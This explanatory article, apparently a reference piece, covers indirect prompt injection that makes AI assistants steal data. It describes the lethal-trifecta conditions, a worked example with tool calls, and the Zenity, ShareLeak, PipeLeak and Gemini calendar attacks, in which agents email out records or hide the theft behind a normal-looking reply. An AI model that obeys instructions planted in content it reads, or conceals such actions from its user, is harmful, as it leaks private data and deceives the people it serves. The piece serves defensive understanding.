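# Hijacked AI assistants that send stolen data by email, chat message or calendar invite

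## How can an assistant be made to send private data to a stranger?

An AI assistant, also called an agent, is a language model connected to tools that let it read data and take actions. Many companies let such assistants read mail, search documents and look up customers, and also send email, post chat messages and create calendar events. An attacker can use this combination to steal data without breaking into anything. The attacker plants instructions in something the assistant will read, such as an email or a shared document, and the assistant carries them out with the access its user gave it. Security researchers call this technique "indirect prompt injection". "Exfiltration" is their term for moving private data to someone who has no right to it.

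A language model only produces text, and a program around it carries out actions. The program gives the model a list of functions, each with a name and blanks to fill in. A function for sending email, for example, has blanks for the recipient, subject and body. When the model outputs a request to run a function, known as a tool call, the program runs the function, adds the result to the model's input, and lets the model continue. The program reaches services like Outlook, Salesforce or Slack through software links called connectors.

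An agent can plan its own sequence of calls as it works. Microsoft says that in Copilot Studio, its product for companies to build their own agents, an orchestrator plans several steps for each request or incoming event and can freely chain tools and document searches. Microsoft's security researchers compare this to running code, because anyone who can influence the plan can indirectly run operations inside the company.

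### Why the model acts on text it was only supposed to read

The model receives the company's standing instructions, the user's request, the emails that a tool call brings back and its own earlier output as one continuous run of text. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published in December 2025, David C, a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, wrote that a model only predicts what comes next and has no internal distinction between data and instructions. SQL injection is a much older attack, in which someone types a database command into a web form and the database runs it. Programmers solved that with parameterised queries, which keep the form's contents separate so that the database never treats them as a command. Language models have no equivalent separation. If a recruiter's assistant scores CVs, a candidate with no access to the system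 can hide an instruction in a CV, and the assistant may act on it.

Developers put tags around each stretch of text to show whether it came from the user, a tool or the model itself, and they train the model to obey the user's text and treat the tool's only as information. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, tested whether the tags work. They trained a classifier on models' internal activity, using identical passages under different tags so that it could learn only the effect of the tag. They then ran it on a conversation about gardening, all of it placed under the user's tag. Style outweighed the tag, with passages written like a model's reasoning registering as the model's own reasoning at 85% and as user text at only 2%.

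Across 1,000 attempts to make an agent send out data, Ye and colleagues found that the success rate rose with the same confusion, from 2% where it measured lowest to 70% where it measured highest. In a separate experiment, an agent had to summarise a web page that contained a hidden command to upload a file of secrets. The plain command succeeded 0 to 2% of the time on every model but one. When the researchers added forged reasoning that imitated the model's own, success rose to between 56 and 70%. These were OpenAI models from 2025, so the rates are already dated, but the experiment still shows that a small change by the attacker can make the command much more effective.

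Wording matters for the same reason. *The Framing Gap* (2026) reports a test of agents that had been told to protect a secret. GPT-4o, an older model, leaked nothing across ten standard types of injection. When the researchers presented the same disclosure as a routine technical requirement, the strongest wordings made it leak every time. They add that rates like these depend on the wordings a tester chooses, which is a reason to be cautious about any single success rate.

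It is less clear how the confusion arises inside the model. Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026) found in *Readable Before Actionable* that a classifier could use a model's internal activity to tell instructions from data, even after the content and format had changed. But a signal that researchers can detect doesn't necessarily control what the model does next, and interventions that worked for one channel of incoming text transferred poorly to others. The model may therefore carry some trace of the distinction without acting on it.

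None of this means that injections usually work. Willison, in *30 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”*, records a July 2026 test in which all 720 injection attempts against Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, failed. Claude Code was running in auto mode, where software decides whether each action may go ahead. That is strong protection for a coding tool, but it comes partly from the check on actions. The test therefore doesn't show that the underlying model can separate data from instructions, and the result doesn't carry over to a mail assistant without the check.

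### The three conditions for theft

An assistant that follows a stranger's instructions is a nuisance. It becomes a means of theft only in certain company. The software developer Simon Willison, one of the people who coined the term prompt injection in 2022, gave the dangerous combination a name that has stuck. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, lists three capabilities:

- access to private data
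- exposure to untrusted content
- the ability to communicate externally in a way that could carry data out

The theft works only if the assistant can read private data, reads text written by outsiders, and can send information out. Without access to private data, it has nothing to leak. If it reads only its user's own words, outsiders cannot give it instructions. If it cannot communicate outward, it may still follow an attacker's instructions, but it cannot send the attacker the data.

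Willison's second and third conditions are both broader than they sound. Untrusted content can come from inside the company. In one of Microsoft's Copilot Studio scenarios, an employee edits a shared document so that the agent fetches a file the employee cannot open. A way out, or egress channel, is any action by which data can leave the assistant's environment. Willison counts any tool that can make a web request, including one that only loads an image or offers the user a link to click.

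A single email connector can supply all three. The inbox is full of private data, anyone can put text into it, and the account can send messages. Willison's example of the same problem is a connector for GitHub, a site where programmers store and discuss code. An assistant using it could read public issues that an attacker might have filed, open private code, and publish a proposed change containing the private material.

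By mid-2025 Willison could list attacks of this kind on Microsoft 365 Copilot, Slack, several Google products and ChatGPT, among others. The vendors had fixed nearly all of them promptly, usually by blocking the specific route the data took out. Willison still thinks the ability to send data out is generally the easiest of the three conditions to remove. OpenAI took this approach with Lockdown Mode, a ChatGPT setting that reached personal accounts in June 2026. It restricts outbound network requests but doesn't stop injected instructions from reaching the model.

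David C mentions a more drastic rule that when a model processes information from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's. The rule came out of an exchange between Willison and Baibhav Bista. Its logic is hard to fault, but a mail assistant would lose access to files and the ability to send messages whenever it opened a stranger's email, so it could not do much of what people want it for.

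### A worked example

Suppose Marit Solberg buys parts for Halden Pumps, an invented manufacturer. Marit's AI assistant can read mail, search the company's files and send email. A message arrives from an unknown address, apparently about an overdue invoice. The attacker has included a passage further down, in type too small to notice, that asks for the company's current supplier prices and gives an address to send them to.

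Marit does not open the message. At nine o'clock Marit asks the assistant to summarise the morning's mail, and the model makes its first tool call:

```
read_mail
  folder:    Inbox
  received:  today
```

This is exactly what Marit wanted. The program fetches nine messages and adds their full text, small type included, to the text in front of the model. From here a model that treated the passage as mere content would write the summary and stop. In this case the model follows it, and the assistant is now hijacked, meaning that it is carrying out injected instructions. The second call looks for the prices:

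```
search_files
  query:  supplier prices current year
```

The attacker did not know the name of the file, or whether one existed. The search tool takes care of that, and returns a spreadsheet showing what Halden pays each of its suppliers. Then comes the third call:

```
send_email
  to:       billing@northgate-accounts.example
  subject:  Invoice query
  body:     [the contents of the spreadsheet]
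```

The program sends the email from Marit's account. The model then summarizes nine messages, two of which need an answer, and can leave out any mention of that email.

In the last call, the recipient's address came from the attacker's email and the body came from a private file, and Marit supplied neither. Yet Marit could properly have asked for each call on its own, and the mail server handles the message as an ordinary one from an employee who is allowed to send it. Microsoft also observes that hijacked agents stay within their permissions, which makes them hard to detect with traditional controls. In its most similar scenario, a finance agent reads a poisoned invoice email, searches company documents and emails out what it finds.

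David C thinks of such an assistant as an "inherently confusable deputy". In security, a confused deputy is a program that someone with fewer privileges tricks into using its privileges for them. The attacker could not search Halden's files, so they got Marit's assistant to do it. David C argues that ordinary confused deputies can be fixed, but that anyone designing a system with a language model should assume the trick will sometimes work. The designer should then ask how bad the worst outcome would be if the attacker controlled the tools directly.

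The attack can also easily fail. Marit might ask about something else that day, or the model might not act on the passage. But a model's responses vary, and the attacker can send another email with almost no effort. This is why Willison considers filters that catch 95% of attacks inadequate.

### Four delivery routes

The example uses the most direct way to get the spreadsheet to the attacker. There are three others, which differ in what the attacker has to control.

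1. **A message to an address the attacker names.** The assistant writes to a recipient that appears only in the injected instructions, as it did to the invented billing address. The attacker must control both the recipient and the contents.

2. **A reply to an attacker who is already a correspondent.** Had the attacker been quoting for Marit's business for a month, the assistant could have put the prices into its next answer, and no unfamiliar address would have appeared. Willison, in *41 posts tagged “exfiltration-attacks”*, summarises a demonstration of this kind against Atlassian, which makes software for tracking support requests. An outsider submitted a poisoned ticket, an employee used an assistant to work on it, and internal data ended up in the outsider's own ticket.

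3. **An event or post the attacker can see.** The assistant creates a calendar event to which the attacker has an invitation, or posts in a channel that the attacker can read. It need not write to the attacker at all. The proposed code change on GitHub belongs here, because the attacker only has to look at a public page.

4. **A message to the user whose links or images cause a request to the attacker's server.** The email goes to Marit, but it contains an image whose web address includes the stolen data, and Marit's mail program hands that data over when it fetches the image. Microsoft's Copilot Cowork had this weakness in May 2026: it could email the user's own inbox without approval, and opening the message could leak links from which an attacker could download the user's files.

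A single attack may use more than one of these, and they sometimes overlap. For example, a support ticket is a conversation with the person who filed it and may also be a page that others can read.

### What "zero-click" means

Marit didn't click on or approve anything, so researchers would call this a zero-click attack, meaning one that succeeds without any action by the user (Abdullahi, 2025, *First Known Zero-Click AI Exploit*). The label became common for assistants after *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* (Ravia, 2025) made public EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot.

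The victim often does play a small part, as Marit did by asking for a summary. In December 2026, Simonovich (2026) disclosed in *ReLeak* three more zero-click attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot, all of which began with an email that the victim never had to open. The email sat in the inbox until the victim next asked Copilot an ordinary work question, and Copilot then pulled it in along with other material (Faisal, 2026, *An Unread Email Could Turn Microsoft 365 Copilot Into a Data Thief*; AIAIAI.FYI, 2026, *Cato AI Labs details three ReLeak zero-click attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot*). Microsoft had patched all three by mid-November, and the researchers knew of no use by criminals. ForcedLeak, a 2025 attack on Salesforce's Agentforce, likewise depended on an employee asking the assistant about a sales enquiry that the attacker had submitted.

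Official severity scores also differ on what counts as a user action. SearchLeak, another Copilot flaw, needed one click from the victim. According to Expert Insights' *Microsoft 365 Copilot Flaw Let One Click Exfiltrate Emails, MFA Codes*, Microsoft judged that the flaw required user interaction and scored it 6.5 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database judged that it required none and scored it 7.5.

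In this reference, a zero-click attack is one that needs no click or approval from the victim, though it may require the victim to make an ordinary request to the assistant. That requirement offers limited protection because asking the assistant about one's mail is a normal use of the product. Some agents start without a request. Microsoft's finance agent, for example, starts work whenever an email reaches its mailbox, so the attacker's own message triggers it.

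## How were customer-service agents made to email out customer records?

A customer-service agent has to read what strangers send it. The company gives it an inbox or web form that anyone can use, a connection to the customer database so it can look up who is writing, and an email tool so it can pass the enquiry on. This design meets all three of Willison's conditions. Some agents also start automatically when a message arrives, as Microsoft's finance agent does.

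Two security companies used this method against widely used products. Zenity attacked a Copilot Studio agent in early 2025. Capsule Security, a startup, attacked Copilot Studio that November. It also attacked Agentforce, a platform for building agents that work with a company's Salesforce data. In all three cases, the agent sent the data out in an ordinary email.

### Zenity's copy of a McKinsey agent

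In late October 2024, Microsoft released a video about an agent that the consulting firm McKinsey had built in Copilot Studio. Customers emailed requests to a shared inbox. The agent looked up each customer's earlier projects, picked the best-suited consultant, and emailed that consultant the request and the background. No person was involved until the consultant opened the email.

Zenity Labs' *AgentFlayer* describes how Zenity's researchers built a smaller agent with the same parts as the one in the video. Copilot Studio requires no programming, so they mostly wrote instructions in plain English and chose tools. The agent started whenever an email from anyone reached its inbox. It could search one "knowledge" file, a table that matched customer accounts to the employees who looked after them. It could also send email and fetch records from Salesforce, which served as the customer relationship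 management system (CRM), a company's database of customers and sales contacts. The researchers checked that the agent behaved as they intended, then attacked it.

They played an outsider who knew only the inbox's address, and sent four kinds of request:

1. The first email told the agent to send back the names of its knowledge sources. The agent replied with them.
2. The second, which differed only slightly, asked for its tools. The reply named the email tool and the Salesforce tool, as well as a search tool that Copilot Studio runs behind the scenes.
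3. The third asked for the contents of the knowledge file, using the file name from the first reply. The whole file came back.
4. The fourth told the agent to fetch customer records with the Salesforce tool and mail them to the attacker. It did that too.

Unlike the attacker in the Halden Pumps example, Zenity's attacker could ask the agent questions first. If an agent answers emails from outsiders, an outsider can use its answers to plan the theft, then tell it exactly which file and tool to use, so the model has less to work out.

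The agent also had no reason to email the attacker as part of its job. It was supposed to forward requests to colleagues, but its email tool let it send to outside addresses too.

The attacks extracted a little less data than the headings suggest. The knowledge file had about ten rows, though the second part of Zenity Labs' *AgentFlayer* puts the capacity at about 100 rows in a single run. The researchers describe the Salesforce theft as taking the entire CRM, but the attacker's inbox received dozens of records, as many as one email could hold. Mitchell's (2025) headline, *A Customer Service AI Agent Spits Out Complete Salesforce Records*, is more accurate, because the individual records were complete. An attacker would have to repeat the request to empty a large database. At 100 records per email, a company with 20,000 customers would take 200 emails, if the attacker could get the agent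 to resume where it had stopped. That is still easy to automate, but the company's security staff might notice 200 similar messages.

### Microsoft's fix in April 2025

Zenity reported the problem to Microsoft on February 21, 2025. Microsoft acknowledged the report a week later, confirmed the behaviour on March 13, and issued a fix on April 24. Zenity tested the fix the next day and found that its attack emails no longer worked. On April 28 Microsoft paid Zenity an $8,000 bounty. It rated the flaw critical and listed its impact as information disclosure.

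Sharbat (2025) made the thefts public on July 7 in *A Copilot Studio Story 2*, which described the attack for Zenity. Zenity later presented it at the Black Hat USA security conference under the name AgentFlayer, together with attacks on ChatGPT, Google Gemini and other products (listed in The Decoder's *Agent-based AI systems face growing threats from zero-click and one-click exploits*). Office 365 for IT Pros' *Copilot Studio Agent Vulnerability to Prompt Injection* (2025) found Zenity's report sobering, although its writer is instinctively suspicious of security researchers' reports after seeing too many overhyped ones.

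Microsoft did not tell Zenity what it had changed. From their own tests, the researchers concluded that the fix was mainly a classifier, a separate program that screens incoming text and blocks anything it identifies as an injection. If they are right, the attack stopped working because the classifier detected its text, and the agent itself was as exposed as before. Anyone could still start it by email, and it could still read Salesforce and send email to any address.

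Zenity thinks the new filter isn't enough, since an attacker can rephrase an injection, change its tone or language, or bury it in a harmless topic. The researchers compare the fix to putting one sample of a virus on a blocklist, and they state flatly that prompt injection remained possible in Copilot Studio afterwards. They did not publish a second attack that got past the filter, so in July 2025 their claim was a well-founded prediction.

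### What a replica on test data can show

The customer records in the experiment were invented, but the replica ran on Microsoft's actual service, with the same kinds of trigger and tools that a paying Microsoft customer would use. Those tools handle invented and real records in the same way. Microsoft also confirmed the behaviour and paid for the report. Together, these results show that an outsider could hijack an agent of this design and make it email out data it could read.

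It's unclear whether McKinsey's own agent would have done the same. Zenity says McKinsey set its agent to respond to any email, but Zenity was working from a promotional video. McKinsey's agent had its own instructions and drew on several databases instead of one Salesforce connection. It may also have had limits on outgoing mail, which a promotional video would probably not mention. Zenity describes its work as a demonstration of how an attack on a real agent would begin, which is fair as a description of the method, but the work isn't evidence that McKinsey lost anything.

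The researchers also gave no success rate. They published the emails that worked but didn't say how many failed, so readers can't tell whether the method works one time in two or one time in fifty. The replica had no security team watching its outgoing mail. A company with a good one might have caught the first odd reply, which listed the agent's data sources, before the attacker got to the customer records.

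### ShareLeak, from a web form to an Outlook email

On November 24, 2025, seven months after Microsoft's fix, Capsule found a way to attack Copilot Studio. It named the attack ShareLeak because it began in SharePoint, Microsoft's service for sharing a company's documents, lists and forms. In December, Tenable's *Microsoft Copilot Studio Security Risk* (2025) described a travel-booking agent, built with the same product, that revealed card data, though in the chat and not by email.

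Capsule published its findings on April 15, 2026, the day it announced its first $7 million of funding. CSO Online's *Copilot and Agentforce fall to form-based prompt injection tricks* (2026) and VentureBeat's *Microsoft patched a Copilot Studio prompt injection. The data exfiltrated anyway* (2026) described the attack that day. It worked where a company had a SharePoint form that outsiders could fill in and each submission started an agent. The attacker typed instructions into an ordinary field, such as the comments field, and Copilot Studio added them to the agent's own instructions without cleaning them first. The agent then looked up customer data, including names, addresses and phone numbers, in the SharePoint lists it could reach and emailed the data through Outlook to an address the attacker controlled.

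The attacker's comment contained a forged system message, which is text made to look like the standing instructions a company gives its agent. The trick resembles the forged reasoning that Ye and colleagues tested. If Capsule is right that the comment and the real instructions reached the model joined together, the model here had even less information for telling the forged instructions from the real ones.

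Microsoft's safety mechanisms flagged the request as suspicious during Capsule's tests, but the data was still sent. Both news accounts take this from Capsule, and neither explains why the flag didn't stop the email. The filter may only have been able to raise an alert, or it may have raised one too late. If a filter doesn't stop the email, a company relying on it learns of the theft only after the data is gone.

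The other safeguard was data loss prevention, software that looks for sensitive material leaving a company. VentureBeat reports that it was never triggered, because the agent sent the email through an Outlook action it had permission to use. Marit's mail server had the same problem.

### The patch did not fail

VentureBeat's headline can easily give the impression that Microsoft's patch didn't work. Claw Times, a smaller news site, read it that way and reported that a four-month-old patch had not fully prevented the theft, calling this the "critical finding".

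The evidence suggests that the patch worked. Microsoft confirmed the flaw on December 5, 2025 and patched it on January 15, 2026, three months before VentureBeat's article. In the body of that article, the data leaves "anyway" despite the safety filter, and the passage doesn't mention the patch. The article also advises companies to search their records from November 24 to January 15 for signs of an attack, which assumes that the patch closed the hole. Capsule Security (2026) describes ShareLeak as patched in its press release. The startup sells a rival product, so it would very likely have said so if it had bypassed the patch.

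The data left before the patch. Nobody has reported a test from after January 15 with Capsule's text or a reworded version of it, and Microsoft has not described what it changed. The patch may have altered how Copilot Studio combines a form with an agent's instructions, which would be a lasting improvement, or it may have added one more pattern to a filter. VentureBeat's suggested search also starts too late, because November 24 is when Capsule found the flaw, which must have existed for some time before that.

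Microsoft applied the patch on its own servers, so customers had nothing to install. It also listed the flaw as CVE-2026-21520 in Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE), a public catalogue of known security flaws. The catalogue entry, Microsoft's *Copilot Studio Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026), scores the flaw 7.5 out of 10, which counts as high. The attack was not complex, and the attacker needed no account and no action from a user. STAR Labs' *CVE-2026-21520* (2026) shows that Microsoft separately rated the flaw critical on its own scale, so it is correct to call ShareLeak either "high" or "critical".

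Microsoft's severity score of 7.5 covers only the loss of secrecy. Microsoft recorded no harm to integrity, the part of the score for unauthorised changes, even though the agent also sent an email that nobody at the company wanted. Similar thefts have scored much higher, with EchoLeak at 9.3 and ForcedLeak at 9.4. These scores are a poor guide to which of the attacks a company should worry about most.

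The entry classifies ShareLeak as command injection, a flaw in which a program fails to neutralise the special characters that mark a command. David C's objection to the comparison with SQL injection applies here, because Microsoft could strip out text that imitates a system message, but a persuasive request in plain English has no special characters to remove.

On January 24, 2026, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency recorded no known exploitation of the flaw but judged that attackers could automate it. Microsoft had already fixed the flaw when Capsule published the method nearly three months later.

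Microsoft issued a CVE number for ShareLeak, which Capsule called "highly unusual" for a platform on which customers build their own agents. EchoLeak also had one, but it affected Microsoft 365 Copilot, a finished product. The vendor of an agent-building platform can argue that the customer chose the trigger, the data and the tools. Microsoft had accepted Zenity's earlier report without making that argument, and the CVE number also put ShareLeak on the public record.

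### PipeLeak, from a sales enquiry to Agentforce's email action

In PipeLeak, Capsule's second finding, the attacker writes instructions into a company's website contact form. Many companies have a form where anyone can leave a name and a message, which go straight into the CRM as a new lead, meaning a person or company that might become a customer. When an employee asks an Agentforce agent to review or process the lead, the agent follows the attacker's instructions as though they were part of the task. In Capsule's demonstration, the agent retrieved customer data with a function called GetLeadsInformation and sent it out by email.

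According to CSO Online, the agent could fetch and send many leads at once, so a single form submission gave the attacker access to the rest of the database. The employee who had asked about the lead saw no sign that anything had left the company. Naor Paz, Capsule's chief executive, told VentureBeat, "We did not get to any limitation", and added that the agent would keep going until it had leaked the whole CRM. This is a stronger claim than Zenity's, which was that the agent could leak as many records as fit in one email. Paz's claim rests on Capsule's own test setup, and finding no limit there is weaker evidence than emptying a database of realistic size.

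Months earlier, Salesforce had dealt with a similar attack called ForcedLeak, which the security company Noma disclosed in September 2025. ForcedLeak used the same kind of form, but it sent the data out through a web address on an expired domain that Salesforce's software still trusted. The Hacker News (2025) reported that anyone could buy the domain for as little as $5. Salesforce responded by enforcing a list of trusted web addresses, but this didn't stop PipeLeak because the list doesn't apply to emails sent by the agent's own email action.

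### Salesforce's answer

Salesforce acknowledged that the injection worked, but called the theft "configuration-specific" and pointed to an optional setting that requires a person to approve the agent's actions. On this view, a company that let its agent send email and left approval off had chosen to take the risk.

Paz objected, telling VentureBeat, "If the human should approve every single operation, it's not really an agent". That overstates what Salesforce was asking for. A company can require approval only for outgoing email and let the agent read leads, rank them and draft replies on its own. Paz also has a commercial interest, since Capsule sells software that automatically checks each tool call before it runs.

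Capsule's complaint about defaults is harder to answer, since most companies that leave an optional safe setting off will do so because they never looked at it. Salesforce seems to have accepted this. After VentureBeat's article appeared, a Salesforce spokesperson said that the company had "remediated the specific scenario described" and that human confirmation was now on by default for agents' email actions, according to Claw Times, which credits VentureBeat for the statement. Help Net Security's *Capsule Security debuts with $7 million funding to secure AI agent behavior* (2026) also reports that Salesforce confirmed it had addressed the issue. By changing the default, Salesforce doesn't quite withdraw the claim that the risk lay in the configuration, but it does take on more responsibility for that configuration.

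When VentureBeat published its article, Salesforce had not issued a CVE number or a public advisory for PipeLeak. Customers who missed the news coverage would have had no obvious reason to check their old outgoing emails.

The new default covers email, but data can also leave by other routes. In June 2026, Zenity reported another set of flaws in Agentforce, which it named SalesBleed. *Vulnerabilities in Salesforce Agentforce Expose Wider AI Agent Risk* (Poireault, 2026) describes how the attack again began with a public lead form and gave the attacker company names and deal sizes. This time the data left through the domain name system (DNS), the internet's directory of site names, bypassing the list of trusted addresses. Salesforce fixed it on August 18. Within about a year, researchers had used public lead forms to steal data from Agentforce three times, each time by a different route, and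 each of the first two fixes had left the next route open.

### How the three email thefts differ

| | Zenity's replica | ShareLeak | PipeLeak |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Who could trigger the agent** | Anyone who emailed the inbox | Anyone who could submit the form | An employee, by asking about a lead that anyone could have submitted |
| **What read the data** | Copilot Studio's file search and the Salesforce tool | A query of SharePoint lists | Agentforce's GetLeadsInformation function |
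| **Who received it** | The attacker, at an outside address | The attacker, at an outside address | An outside email address |
| **What the fix changed** | Apparently a filter on incoming text | Not public | Closed the reported scenario and turned on human confirmation for email by default |

The tools that read the data matter least in this comparison. Each worked as its makers intended, but could reach far more data than the enquiry required. An agent routing one customer's request needs that customer's record, while Zenity's and Capsule's agents could each fetch dozens.

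A filter on incoming text has to recognise every rewording of an injection. Salesforce's confirmation step holds every email until a person approves it, so it doesn't depend on how the injection is worded. In principle, that makes it more reliable than a filter, provided that the person reads the email before approving it.

Confirmation also needs somebody to be there. In PipeLeak, an employee was already working with the agent and could be shown the outgoing message. A stranger's email or form started the two Copilot Studio agents, which ran in the background with nobody waiting for the result. To add confirmation there, a company would have to assign staff to approve emails all day. Paz's objection has more force in that case, since the company built the agent to save this work.

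Some background agents can be restricted to sending email only within the company, as VentureBeat recommended after ShareLeak. McKinsey's agent wrote to the firm's own consultants, so such a rule would not have interfered with its work. On Zenity's replica of the agent, the rule would have blocked all four replies to the attacker. An agent that answers customers directly could not do its job under the same rule.

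## How can Gemini leak mail and meetings through a calendar event?

A rule that keeps email inside the company doesn't stop an assistant from leaking data through a calendar event. In January 2026 Miggo Security, an application security company, published an attack that made Gemini, Google's AI assistant, copy a user's private meetings into a new event on the user's own calendar, where the attacker could read them. Google confirmed the flaw and has fixed it.

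Gemini reads the titles, times, guests and descriptions of calendar events so that it can answer questions about the user's day. Anyone who sends the user an invitation writes some of that text. Security Boulevard's *Exploiting Google Gemini to Abuse Calendar Invites Illustrates AI Threats* (2026) quotes Miggo's report at length, and describes three steps:

1. The attacker created an event, wrote instructions in its description, and invited the target.
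2. The target later asked Gemini an everyday question, such as whether Saturday was free. To answer, Gemini loaded the relevant events, including the attacker's.
3. Gemini followed the instructions. It summarised the target's meetings on a particular day, wrote the summary into the description of a new event, and replied "it's a free time slot".

The reply hid the theft because it was the kind of answer the target expected. Liad Eliyahu, Miggo's head of research, wrote that the injected text was "plausible as a user request". People do ask Gemini to summarise a day's meetings and to create events, and this request was harmful only because it came from someone other than the user. A filter that looks for suspicious wording would therefore have had little to detect.

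### How the data gets out without an address

Suppose that Halden Pumps, the invented manufacturer, uses Google Calendar and lets its staff see the details of one another's events. Marit Solberg marks Thursday's meeting about dropping a supplier as private, so colleagues see only "Busy" at that hour. A curious colleague sends Marit an invitation with instructions in the description. When Marit next asks Gemini about a free day, its last tool call looks roughly like this:

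```
create_event
  calendar:     Marit Solberg
  title:        Free time
  guests:       none
  description:  [summary of Thursday's meetings]
```

Nobody marked the new event as private, so the colleague can open Marit's calendar and read about the supplier. Google Calendar has applied its rules correctly to both events, but the original meeting's privacy setting doesn't cover copies of its contents.

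This tool call contains no address for the attacker, unlike the email that leaked the supplier prices. Google Calendar stores the text and shows it to anyone with permission to view it. Limiting whom the assistant may invite wouldn't help either, because the event has no guests.

TechRadar's *A Google Gemini security flaw let hackers use calendar invites* instead describes Gemini adding the attacker to the new event, which is probably a mistake. Miggo wrote that the attacker could see the event "in many enterprise calendar configurations", a condition that would hardly matter if the attacker had been invited. As of March 2026, Google's help page *Create & manage your calendar events with Gemini Apps* also listed inviting people among the things Gemini can't do.

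### The calendar settings that the attack depended on

Two settings decide who can read an event in Google Calendar. The owner chooses how much of the calendar each person or group may see, and can also leave an individual event on the default visibility or mark it public or private. Google's *Change the visibility of events or tasks on your calendar* explains how the two combine:

| What the owner lets the other person do | Default event | Private event | Public event |
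|---|---|---|---|
| See only free/busy | "Busy" | "Busy" | All details |
| See all event details | All details | "Busy" | All details |
| Make changes to events | All details | All details | All details |

If Gemini leaves the new event on default visibility, an attacker with free/busy access sees only "Busy". An attacker who can make changes to the calendar can already read the private meetings without Gemini. The attack is therefore most useful to someone who has permission to see all event details, because it reveals the meetings that the target marked private. It might also expose meetings from another calendar that the target doesn't share, since Gemini can work with a user's secondary calendars.

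An outsider can send the invitation, but usually can't read the result unless the target has made the calendar public or shared it with them. The most likely attacker is therefore a colleague, a contractor with a company account, or a criminal who has broken into one.

It's unclear how many companies had the necessary settings, because Miggo wrote "many", SiliconANGLE (2026) wrote "some", and neither gave a count. CyberInsider reports that what the attacker could see depended on how the organisation shared its calendars. At the University of California, Santa Barbara, colleagues can see only whether someone is free or busy by default, and the campus guide calls this Google Calendar's default behaviour. Miggo's attack would have failed there against an event with default visibility. On work accounts, an administrator can limit how much calendar information all employees share.

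The attacker's invitation also has to get onto the target's calendar. Nassi, Cohen and Yair (2025), in *Invitation Is All You Need!*, list Google's three options: show invitations from everyone, only from known senders, or only once the user has responded by email. They expect most people to keep the default. They also note Google's warning that the known-senders option may reveal to a sender that they aren't in the user's contacts, which could discourage people from choosing it. The known-senders option would do little against a colleague who already exchanges email with the target.

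Miggo's demonstration extracted only meeting details, but an event description could also hold text from an email. Google suggests on its help page that users ask Gemini to show an email about an event and then to add that event to the calendar, so Gemini can already read mail and then create an event in one conversation. Miggo's demonstration doesn't show whether an injected instruction could have made Gemini copy private mail this way.

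### Earlier attacks by invitation

Ben Nassi of Tel Aviv University, Stav Cohen of the Technion and Or Yair of the security company SafeBreach had attacked Gemini with invitations about a year before Miggo's report. They reported their findings to Google in February 2025 and published them in August. They assumed that the attacker has a laptop and ordinary computer skills, knows the target's email address, and can send an email, an invitation or a shared document. The assumed target is a private individual who uses Gemini on the web, on a phone or through Google Assistant. The researchers attacked only their own accounts.

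The attacks placed instructions in the titles of invitations and the subject lines of emails, which Gemini reads when the user asks what is coming up. Many of them took effect only after the user sent a second message. Like Copilot Studio, Gemini has an orchestrator, which calls separate agents for Calendar, Gmail, home devices and so on. These agents can't start one another, but each passes its output back to the orchestrator. The attacker's instructions could therefore reach the orchestrator in the Calendar agent's output and stay in the conversation. When the user typed something like "thanks", the orchestrator followed those instructions and called a different agent.

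Nassi and colleagues rated 14 scenarios with a method adapted from ISO/SAE 21434, a cybersecurity standard for cars. Each rating combines impact with likelihood. Impact is the worst of four kinds of harm: financial, operational, safety and privacy. Likelihood is the average of six scores from 0 to 3, for things like the equipment, expertise and user involvement an attack needs. An average of 2.4 or more counts as "very likely".

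| Risk | Scenarios |
|---|---|
| **Critical** | Stealing emails; a worm that spreads by email; streaming video of the user; opening the windows at home |
| **Very high** | Stealing meeting details; phishing |
| **High** | Abusive messages; switching on the boiler; controlling the lights; locating the user |
| **Medium** | Spam; deleting calendar events; downloading a file |
| **Low** | Disinformation |

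The researchers say 73% of the threats were high to critical, but in their table it is 10 out of 14, or 71%. They showed the video attack twice, once through an invitation and once through an email, and counting it twice would give 11 out of 15, or 73%. They also describe all 14 scenarios as demonstrated, although the disinformation case relies on earlier work by the security researcher Johann Rehberger, and the worm is a prediction based on the email theft.

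The likelihood scores measure how much effort an attack takes, not how often it succeeds. None of the six factors covers the calendar settings that decide whether an invitation appears at all. The paper discusses those settings at length elsewhere, but someone who reads only the ratings would miss this limitation.

Three of the scenarios involve mail or calendar data leaving the account, and all three rely on the phone's web browser:

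- **Meetings.** One invitation made Gemini put the names of the day's events into a web address. A second made it open that address when the user said thanks. The attacker's server received the titles of six meetings.
- **Emails.** An email with instructions in its subject line did the same with the inbox, and the server received the subject of one email.
- **The worm.** It would use the same route to collect emails and contacts, and then send the poisoned email on to those contacts.

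The email theft is smaller than its "critical" rating suggests, because the scale gives any theft of emails the highest privacy score, whether the attacker gets one subject line or a whole mailbox. These attacks worked only on Android phones, since Gemini needed the phone's permission to open other apps.

### No documented case of Gemini emailing out a mailbox

In the attacks on Copilot Studio and Agentforce, the agent itself emailed out the stolen records. No documented demonstration shows the Gemini product doing that with a user's mailbox. One likely reason is that it could not send email itself. Nassi and colleagues list writing draft emails among what Gemini's assistants could do in early 2025, but a person has to send the draft.

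Several other findings can look like exceptions. Tenable's *The Trifecta* covers three Gemini flaws that Google has since fixed. In that research, a user's saved information and location went out through Gemini's browsing tool. SecurityWeek's *Google Gemini Tricked Into Showing Phishing Message Hidden in Email* describes how the researcher Marco Figueroa hid text in an email so that Gemini's summary displayed a fake warning. The warning could trick the user into giving something away, but Gemini itself sent nothing. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025), by Google researchers, comes closest to the direct version. It examines how a malicious email can steer a Gemini model that has email tools, but this was a research test and no real mailbox leaked.

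Gemini has no send button, but it can trigger one kind of email. When it changes an event that has guests, Google Calendar may notify them by email, and Google's help page warns that Gemini can't undo this. The notification goes to people already on the guest list, which is much more limited than being able to write to any address.

### What Google changed in 2025

Google asked Nassi and colleagues for 90 days to fix the problems. On June 13, 2025 it described five layers of protection in *Mitigating prompt injection attacks with a layered defense strategy* (2025):

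1. Classifiers scan emails, files and other content for malicious instructions and leave out what they catch.
2. Extra instructions around the content remind the model to stick to the user's task.
3. Gemini doesn't load images from outside web addresses, and it removes suspicious links from its answers.
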